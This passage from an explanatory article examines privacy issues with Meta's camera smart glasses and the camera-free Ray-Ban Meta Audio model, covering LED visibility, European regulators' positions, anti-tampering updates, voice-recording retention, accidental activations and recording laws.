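A better experiment would have someone wear the glasses in a café, record half of the conversations, and then ask the other people whether they had seen a light. None of the studies described here did this. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review of smart-glasses research, notes the same gap in an earlier study, which relied on wearers' experiences and accounts of bystanders instead of measuring how often bystanders detected recording. The share of people who notice the light is therefore unknown,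 but the Hamburg tests are the best available evidence that it is low outdoors.

A sound would reach people who are facing away. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers wanted one. Meta considers a loud sound impractical, and a beep at every photo would indeed be unwelcome at a wedding or in a library. In follow-up interviews with 20 researchers and experienced users, Wang and colleagues found more generally that warnings people can't miss also disrupt whatever is going on.

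### Do people know what it means?

A recording light doesn't help bystanders who notice it but mistake it for something else, such as a battery indicator. Snap's Spectacles, an earlier brand of camera glasses, had a ring of LEDs that lit up during recording. *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019) quotes one owner as saying that in most clips of people, someone was asking "What's that light?" They had noticed the light but didn't know it meant they were already being recorded.

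Camera glasses are more familiar now, but 37.5% of the bystanders in the Chinese survey still said the light meant nothing to people who didn't know the product. Participants who knew more about smart glasses rated the light more highly, but even current users rated it only around the middle of the scale. Explaining the light would therefore probably help but not solve the problem.

Meta began a public campaign about the light in August 2026. *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) quotes a billboard in Los Angeles: "The light lets everyone around you know when you do."

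On Gen 2, the camera can be on while the light is off, because the wearer may be asking a visual question. The billboard is about capturing "the moment", meaning photos and videos that the wearer keeps, but a passer-by could easily take it to mean that the camera is off whenever the light is off.

Meta says it blurs faces in such photos and keeps the photos out of the wearer's gallery. That reasonably addresses the concern of a woman worried about appearing in a pickup video, but it does little for someone who objects to Meta or its contractors having the picture at all.

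### Can people object in time?

The light flashes as the wearer takes a photo, so a bystander who sees it can ask the wearer to delete the photo but can't stop it from being taken. A video gives bystanders more time to respond.

Wang and colleagues asked bystanders what they would do in six situations. Depending on the situation, 52% to 80% said they would avoid the camera, but only 26% to 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. In most situations, 10% to 15% said they would accept the recording. This rose to 35% in a work meeting, probably because people find it awkward to challenge a colleague or boss.

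These are intentions, and people are often less assertive in person than on a questionnaire. Even those who speak up have to trust the wearer. Meta advises owners to stop recording if anyone objects, but the glasses can't enforce that, and a bystander can't check whether the wearer has deleted a file.

The losses at each step compound quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of bystanders notice the light, 70% of those understand it, and 70% of those object. Only about a third of all bystanders would then object.

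### What European regulators asked for

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked Facebook for clarifications on 10 September 2021, the day after Ray-Ban Stories went on sale, according to a Reuters story in The Peninsula. A week later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021) published a statement on behalf of both authorities. The regulators compared the glasses with phones and objected that the glasses had only "a very small indicator light" to warn people.

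The two authorities wanted Facebook to demonstrate that the light worked and to run an information campaign. They said nobody had shown them that Facebook or Ray-Ban had tested the light comprehensively in the field.

The campaign ran on television and radio and explained how to tell when the glasses were recording, according to Silicon Republic. Meta also made the recording light larger on its next model. But it still hasn't met the more important request, which was to publish figures that would let outsiders judge how often people see the light.

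By 2026 German authorities disagreed about the light. In August Thomas Fuchs, the head of Hamburg's authority, told the broadcaster ARD that his office's tests had found it too faint to see reliably in normal daylight. *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* (Carey, 2026) reports that Fuchs also said a ban on smart glasses could be possible. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, thought it couldn't currently ban them, because the light shows when they are recording. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) describes both positions.

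Hamburg has the stronger case on visibility, at least for the 2023 model, because its investigators tested the light in different conditions. Whether a hard-to-see light justifies a ban is a separate legal question.

The authority's final report, published on 10 September 2026, concluded that wearers, as well as Meta, are responsible under EU data protection law for recording strangers. If a wearer relies on consent, the bystander must learn who is filming and why before the recording starts, and a dim light can't convey that. The wearer would have to announce the recording aloud, for example, or wear a visible sign.

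Under the Hamburg privacy regulator's interpretation of EU privacy rules, owners may "generally" not record anyone outside their close family and friends, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026). The regulator allowed that a blind wearer's need for help could sometimes outweigh a bystander's interests. Courts could disagree with the regulator's interpretation.

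### Tampering, and Meta's updates

Some owners have disabled the light so they can record without it, and some people charge to do this for others. Meta forbids tampering in its terms of service, removes advertisements for this work from its platforms, and takes legal action against sellers.

Meta has released several software changes in response:

- In July 2026 a mandatory update, version 26, made the glasses disable the camera if they detect that someone has physically damaged the light. Before that, they checked only whether something was covering it.
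- On 27 August Alex Himel, Meta's head of wearables, announced that the glasses would check the light throughout a recording instead of only at the start.
- Version 128, which also brought walking directions, followed at the beginning of September with what Keverenge calls "additional anti-tampering measures".

The numbering is confusing because Bonggolto calls the September release version 28. The August and September changes may be the same change, because Himel didn't name a software version and the first reports of version 128 appeared five days after the announcement.

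It isn't entirely clear which models have these protections. Fortune says the July update is for "second-generation" glasses, which could mean Gen 2 or the 2023 model, given how Meta numbers its generations. Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* says the update went to all the Ray-Ban and Oakley models and the own-brand Meta Glasses.

Neither Keverenge nor Bonggolto lists the models that get the version 128 measures. Keverenge mentions that a 2023 Wayfarer owner in the UK and a Gen 2 owner in Peru both received version 129, the next release. So both generations get current software, but the 2023 model's older hardware may not support every check. Gen 3 went on sale later, and Meta says on its privacy page that all its AI glasses disable the camera if they detect tampering.

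Nobody seems to have published an independent test of version 128's measures. The Hamburg investigators got around the safeguard on the glasses they tested, and one of the gaps they found was the one Meta closed in August. They probably tested the glasses before then, since the technical work began in 2025. Kuo cites an Engadget report from August 2026 that a cheap workaround still defeated the light. Version 128 may have stopped that workaround, but Meta hasn't said that it did.

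Kuo explains that the August change is harder to get right than it sounds because repeated checks use battery power, but longer gaps between them let a person record more before the camera stops. Meta hasn't published the interval between checks.

On 1 September Himel said that owners had tampered with fewer than 0.1% of all the glasses Meta had sold (Capelouto, 2026, *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*). For the seven million pairs sold in 2025, that would be fewer than 7,000. But Meta can count only the tampering it detects, so its total is most likely to miss the cleverest methods.

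Himel also argued that people wouldn't go to such lengths to disable the light if it didn't work. This is plausible, because a man who secretly films women has no reason to disable a light he thinks nobody will see. But the argument applies only to people who tamper with the light. Software updates won't stop others who may film with the light on and rely on nobody noticing.

### Himel's June promise and Gen 3

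When Meta launched its own-brand glasses in June 2026, Song asked Himel about men using Meta's glasses to harass women. Himel said Meta knew of "a handful of ways" people were tampering, and that updates to tackle the problem directly would arrive "really soon".

Meta kept that promise and released the first update within weeks. But both the promise and the updates mainly addressed tampering. The updates didn't make the light easier to see in sunlight or turn it on for visual questions.

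Gen 3 didn't do so either, as far as Meta has said. Tom's Guide said in September that it had the "same privacy controls" and called the changes mostly cosmetic. The updates had already reached existing glasses by then and Gen 3 could include them, so this doesn't contradict Himel. A decision made in June also couldn't have changed much about hardware that went on sale three months later.

Still, a new generation was the natural time to improve the light itself. Kuo argues that software can't fully solve the tampering problem, because the wearer physically controls the device that does the checking. An Apple patent application from August 2026 describes one alternative, in which a protected chip plays a warning sound when recording starts and a separate protected microphone confirms that the sound played. This is far from a product, but it shows that Meta had options other than more updates.

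Meta may also be considering glasses that use the camera much more often. According to Biometric Update, the Financial Times reported two days after Meta's July announcement about tampering that Meta was developing a prototype that could listen continuously and take a photo every few seconds. The prototype might do this without turning on the recording light.

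## Does removing the camera settle the privacy concerns?

Removing the camera settles the biggest concern, covert filming, but it reassures only people who know the glasses in front of them have no camera. Ray-Ban Meta Audio still has microphones, and Meta still keeps recordings of what owners ask, along with anything their companions say at the time.

| Objection | With Ray-Ban Meta Audio |
|---|---|
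| Men secretly film women and post the videos | Removed |
| The assistant takes photos while the capture LED is off | Removed |
| Owners disable the capture LED | Removed |
| Meta may add face recognition | Removed for these glasses |
| Contractors see private moments | Reduced to what they can hear or read |
| Glasses record by accident | Reduced to sound |
| Bystanders can't tell when glasses are recording | Remains for sound |
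| Bystanders have no say in what Meta keeps | Remains for sound |
| Other people nearby may be wearing a camera | Remains |

Everything marked "removed" requires a lens, which a software update can't add, so removing the camera is more dependable than any safeguard on the camera models. For example, Arntz (2026) notes in *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase* that Meta's phone app contained unreleased face-recognition code. The code was inactive, but only owners of the camera glasses have to trust Meta to keep it that way, because the Audio glasses can't capture images of faces.

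Sound is also much less useful to a man who makes pickup videos. Few people would watch a clip with no picture, and strangers would find it harder to identify a woman from her voice than from her face.

### When the microphones listen

The assistant on the Audio glasses generally begins listening after "Hey Meta" or a press of the action button. TechSpot reported at launch that it begins listening only then, but Meta's voice notice also lists commands that need no wake phrase, such as "pause music" while music is playing and "play message" after the glasses announce a new message.

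To catch these commands, the glasses have to check speech for extra phrases at those times, and many people will buy the Audio glasses mainly to play music. Meta doesn't say whether any of that sound leaves the glasses before they recognize a phrase. The notice dates from July 2025, so the details may differ on the new model.

Unless the owner turns the setting off, the microphones also stay on briefly after most requests and can pick up whatever a friend says next.

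The Audio glasses listen continuously during live translation, which has to follow a whole conversation, and during phone calls, when the microphones send sound to the other person until someone hangs up. A customer could easily conclude otherwise from Sunglass Hut's guide for shop staff, which describes continuous listening as happening only in live AI, a feature that needs a camera.

### Can the wearer record a conversation?

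Meta doesn't seem to offer a voice recorder. In June 2026, its help-centre index, *AI glasses*, listed none, and it listed live captions only for the glasses with a screen. Meta could have added a recorder with the Audio glasses in September, but the publicity would probably have mentioned it.

Removing the camera probably makes it harder to record sound too. Someone wearing Gen 3 can record a conversation by filming it with sound, but the Audio glasses can't record video.

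Live translation is the feature most like a recorder. Its transcript covers both sides of the conversation, according to Meta's *Speaking Our Languages*, so a shopkeeper's words stay in writing on the tourist's phone, at least for a while.

It is less clear what happens to the transcript afterwards. Meta's voice notice doesn't mention translation, so its storage limits may or may not apply. Owners can check what stays in the app by translating a few sentences, ending the session and looking for them.

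A wearer could get around the missing recorder by calling a second phone and recording the call there. But the same method works with any Bluetooth headset, and a phone in a pocket can record a conversation on its own. Microphones in glasses therefore add much less to what a phone can already do than a camera at eye level does.

### Does a light show that the glasses are listening?

The glasses have a notification LED, but only the wearer can see it. It sits inside the right arm, according to *Getting Started with Your Meta Glasses*, a guide from the optician MyEyeDr. The LED signals voice controls and calls, among other things, and Meta's *Notification LED on AI glasses* explains how to change its brightness.

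Meta has built its protections for bystanders around the camera. *Bystander Privacy*, which sets out Meta's approach, discusses photos, video and the capture LED, but not microphones. The Sunglass Hut guide recommends answering worried customers by "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED", so staff will need a different answer for the Audio glasses, which have no camera.

In ordinary use, people nearby get a warning because they hear the wearer say "Hey Meta". Unlike the capture LED, this warning works in bright sun and for people behind the wearer. But they may not realise that the glasses are also recording their voices, and they get no warning if the glasses wake by accident.

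### What Meta keeps, and who can hear it

By default, Meta stores recordings and transcripts for up to a year. If its systems detect that the owner didn't mean to start the assistant, Meta labels the recording a "false wake" and deletes it within 90 days of detecting it.

If the glasses mistakenly record part of a private conversation on 1 March and Meta's systems detect the mistake that day, the recording should be deleted by 30 May. If they never detect it, Meta may keep the recording until the following March.

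Meta uses software and "trained reviewers" to process the recordings. It changes the pitch of the voices before people review them, which should make a speaker harder to recognize. But the words stay the same, so a reviewer could still identify someone who gives their name and address. Reviewers may also read transcripts. According to eWeek, the Kenyan contractors did this when they checked the assistant's answers.

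Whether owners can refuse to have their voice recordings stored depends on where they live. In April 2025 Meta emailed owners about new settings that removed the option to switch off this storage, according to MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025). The Decoder reported that owners could still delete recordings by hand or disable voice control.

According to Engadget, owners in the EU can still opt out of storage, but those in the US can't. Under Meta's notice for India, owners can also choose whether to store their recordings. Owners of Ray-Ban Stories can switch storage off too, in which case Meta deletes each recording immediately after processing it.

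The assistant evidently doesn't need a year's worth of stored audio to work. Meta keeps the recordings to improve its products, and it could give American owners of the Audio glasses the same choice it gives users in Europe without changing the hardware. That would do more to address the remaining privacy problem than anything Meta has announced for these glasses.

For now, owners can delete recordings in the app under "Voice activity log". They can also download the log, and Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses* explains how to view it. Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses* suggests disabling "Hey Meta" so that nothing can trigger it by accident. Audio owners lose more than camera owners by doing this, because the assistant is a large part of what their glasses do.

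A bystander can't use any of these controls. They don't have the app, and usually won't know that there is a recording to delete.

### Recordings nobody asked for

*Some Ray-Ban Meta owners say their glasses are listening without being asked* (Keverenge, 2026) appeared in Android Authority on 13 October 2026, the day the Audio glasses began shipping. One owner had found ordinary conversations saved as audio and text in the Meta AI app, although nobody had said the wake phrase. The owner reported the same problem with three pairs, including Gen 2 and Gen 3 models, and said it began after a software update.

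The owner had already turned off the setting that allows follow-up requests without "Hey Meta", so it doesn't explain the recordings. The notification LED sometimes came on during normal conversation. Several other owners described similar activations.

The problem affected three pairs, so a single faulty device is unlikely to be the cause. But one person owned all three, so a setting on that person's account or phone could be responsible. Keverenge's publication hadn't reproduced the problem and had no evidence that it was widespread.

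Meta replied the same day that "this issue has been resolved," so something had probably gone wrong. The headline of TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* calls this an admission, but Meta didn't go that far. Arntz points out that Meta hasn't explained what caused the issue, how many people it affected or what happened to the audio.

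Meta's support staff had told the owner to switch off microphone and camera permissions, among other things. Switching off the microphones on the Audio glasses would leave them usable only as speakers. Support also suggested disabling automatic updates, but Arntz sensibly advises against disabling them permanently, because updates can contain security fixes.

None of these reports involved the Audio glasses, but those glasses most likely run the same assistant and could have the same kind of fault. Removing the camera would not prevent it.

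Meta's notice gives no false-activation rate, but researchers have studied the problem in smart speakers. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois et al., 2020) tested several models by playing them 134 hours of television. In the worst cases, the speakers activated by mistake almost once an hour, and on some devices a tenth of these activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough for about 25 words.

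That rate may not apply to "Hey Meta" in 2026, because the speakers had different wake phrases and glasses can favour the wearer's voice. But people also wear glasses in places where they wouldn't take a speaker, such as a friend's kitchen or a doctor's waiting room.

### Why secret sound can be riskier in law than silent video

Many countries have laws against secretly recording speech, which often began as laws against wiretapping. These laws may not cover silent video, so the lack of a camera may not make the Audio glasses legally safer.

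**US federal law.** The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to use a device to intercept speech when the speaker reasonably expects that nobody is doing so. The maximum prison sentence is five years. But a person taking part in a conversation may usually record it without telling the others, unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Under this rule, a wearer could record a chat with a friend, but could not leave a device behind to record what people say once the wearer has gone.

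Around a dozen states go further and require everyone's consent for at least some conversations. Section 632 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to intentionally record a "confidential communication" unless all parties agree. Offenders can be fined up to $2,500 per violation, imprisoned, or both. The people recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their losses, whichever is more.

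A conversation isn't confidential if the speakers should expect someone to overhear or record it, so two people shouting to each other on a crowded bus probably aren't protected. The protection probably does cover two colleagues talking in an office with the door closed.

In *People v. Drennan* (2000), a California appeal court considered a camera that a school superintendent had hidden in a principal's office. The court held that section 632 didn't apply, because the camera took pictures without sound. If the superintendent had instead hidden a microphone and recorded a private meeting, section 632 would have applied. Other laws still restrict hidden cameras, especially in bathrooms and changing rooms.

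The California law also covers using an amplifier to eavesdrop. It exempts hearing aids and similar devices for people with impaired hearing, but Meta says Conversation Focus is for people with normal hearing. Using the feature to listen to a private conversation at the next table might be eavesdropping, though amplifying a dinner companion's voice isn't in any ordinary sense.

The federal and California offences both require intent, so a wearer whose glasses activate by accident probably commits neither. The company that receives the recording can still be sued. In 2025 Apple settled a lawsuit over accidental Siri recordings for $95 million, without admitting wrongdoing. According to TechSpot, the owner who reported the Ray-Ban Meta recordings was consulting a lawyer about a possible class action.

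**Europe.** Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data. Whoever decides how to use it needs a legal basis, such as consent, and generally has to tell the person about it. The Sunglass Hut guide names Meta as the company with these duties for the glasses.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, but courts read that exemption narrowly. In the *Ryneš* case (2014), the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath. Hamburg's regulator holds wearers of camera glasses partly responsible for recording strangers, and the same reasoning could apply to wearers who record strangers' voices.

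European countries add their own criminal laws. In Germany, a person who secretly records someone's private speech can go to prison for up to three years. The equivalent offence for pictures has a maximum of two years and is mainly limited to situations such as filming someone at home or in a helpless state.

German law also prohibits listening devices disguised as everyday objects. In 2017, the country's network regulator applied this rule to My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone. The regulator has cited the capture LED as a reason it can't ban Meta's camera glasses, but the Audio glasses appear to have no outward-facing light. Meta's best defence would be that it doesn't sell them for secret listening and doesn't give the wearer a recorder.

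Keverenge mentions The Verge's argument that AI devices blur the meaning of "recording" because they can process speech without saving it as an ordinary audio file. A court may have to decide whether a translation transcript counts as a recording. Until then, a wearer who wants to translate a private conversation should ask first.

### Can anyone tell the two kinds apart?

Someone who can handle the glasses can probably tell whether they have a camera. Ray-Ban prints the product name inside the right arm of its Meta glasses and puts a Meta logo on the hinge. If the Audio glasses follow the same pattern, a court guard can read the name and check the front for a camera lens.

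A guard may not need to identify the exact model, because New York's courthouse rules also cover glasses with microphones, so the version without a camera still wouldn't be allowed in.

A teacher at the front of a classroom would find it harder to tell whether a pupil's glasses have a camera. The printed name is on the inside, and the logo identifies only the maker. The frame shape is a better clue for someone who knows the range, but the camera-free Burbank looks much like the Wayfarer. To check, the teacher would have to ask the pupil to take the glasses off. In an exam, the camera may not be the main worry, because a pupil could use either kind to listen to recorded notes.

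A stranger on a train has the least chance of telling whether the glasses have a camera. Meta has advertised its camera glasses by claiming that "no one realizes" the camera and speaker are there until recording starts. If Meta is right, people won't notice when the camera is missing either. An app such as Nearby Glasses may not help, since it detects Bluetooth signals from the manufacturer and could raise the same alarm for glasses with and without a camera.

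Tom's Guide describes a woman whose beautician wore Meta glasses during a waxing appointment. The glasses weren't recording, but the client still felt violated. The Audio glasses couldn't have filmed her, but she would probably have felt just as bad unless the beautician told her they had no camera and she believed it. Ordinary glasses are the only considerate choice for such an appointment.

Being able to tell whether glasses have a camera will matter more if governments restrict the glasses in everyday places. TechSpot reports that Norway is considering a temporary ban in parks, on beaches and in schools. If such a ban exempted camera-free glasses, someone would have to check on the spot whether a pair had a camera.

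### Do look-alikes reassure people or give cameras cover?

There seem to be no studies of this yet, so this paragraph relies on argument. Camera-free glasses could reassure people by making it less likely that any given pair has a camera. They could also make camera glasses harder to identify, because someone who is filming can claim to be wearing the camera-free version.

Whether removing the camera settles the privacy concerns depends partly on who buys the Audio glasses. In a hypothetical town, 100 people wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses with cameras. If 30 of them switch to the Audio glasses, 70 cameras remain and everyone is a little less likely to encounter one. If 30 new customers buy the Audio glasses instead, the town still has 100 cameras, and they are now among 130 similar pairs.

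In that second case, the share of glasses with a camera falls from 100% to 77%, so people might relax even though the number of cameras is unchanged. A woman in a shop would face the same risk as before and find it slightly harder to recognise.

The cover would be most useful to someone whose glasses attract suspicion. Many people don't recognize camera glasses yet, so wearers often don't need an excuse. The effect is therefore probably small now and would grow as people learn what Meta's glasses look like.

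Meta could reduce the problem by making every camera-free pair look different, for example with a coloured front or a mark on it. People could copy a mark, but that would take more effort than lying. The bigger obstacle is that customers buy Ray-Bans for the way they look, which a visible difference would change.

### Is a camera-free choice real progress?

Atallah (2026) asked this question the day after the launch, in *Will Ray-Ban Meta’s new audio-only glasses be enough...* The reviewers' enthusiasm doesn't settle the question, because Bell praised features that benefit the wearer, such as the sound and battery life. Gangwar did consider other people, and welcomed glasses that drop "the privacy nightmare of cameras on your temples".

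The best argument for calling this progress is that many owners never needed the camera. If they mainly listen to music, as Meta says, each one who switches gives up little and takes a camera out of offices, changing rooms and friends' homes. Camera-free smart glasses weren't new, and Tom's Guide mentions Even Realities, whose chief executive has criticised cameras on glasses. But Meta sells far more smart glasses than anyone else, so its choice of products affects many more people.

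Sceptics can reply that the people who give up the camera will mostly be those who never misused it. A man who buys glasses to film women will still want a camera, and he can buy a pair with one from Meta for $100 less than the Audio glasses. If a third of Meta's customers chose the Audio glasses, the number of cameras would fall by a third, but the number of pickup videos might hardly change.

This objection is strong for harassment but much weaker for the harm that well-meaning owners cause, such as uploading a photo of strangers to ask about a menu, or leaving glasses running in a bedroom. Those incidents should fall roughly in proportion as fewer people wear a camera. The Audio glasses could therefore noticeably reduce careless recording of other people while doing very little about deliberate abuse.

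Sceptics also doubt that Meta has changed direction, because it launched Gen 3 alongside the Audio glasses and is reportedly developing a prototype that would use its camera far more often. But the Audio glasses still have no camera, so a person sitting opposite someone wearing them is less likely to be filmed than a person sitting opposite someone wearing Gen 3.

Withdrawing the camera models would protect bystanders more, but it would also take a useful aid away from blind people, and anyone determined to film could buy camera glasses from another company. Stricter rules on camera use might reduce the loss to blind people, though they would be harder to enforce.

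How much the Audio glasses help privacy therefore depends largely on whether they replace camera glasses or sell in addition to them. Meta could help answer that by publishing how many Audio buyers used to wear camera glasses.
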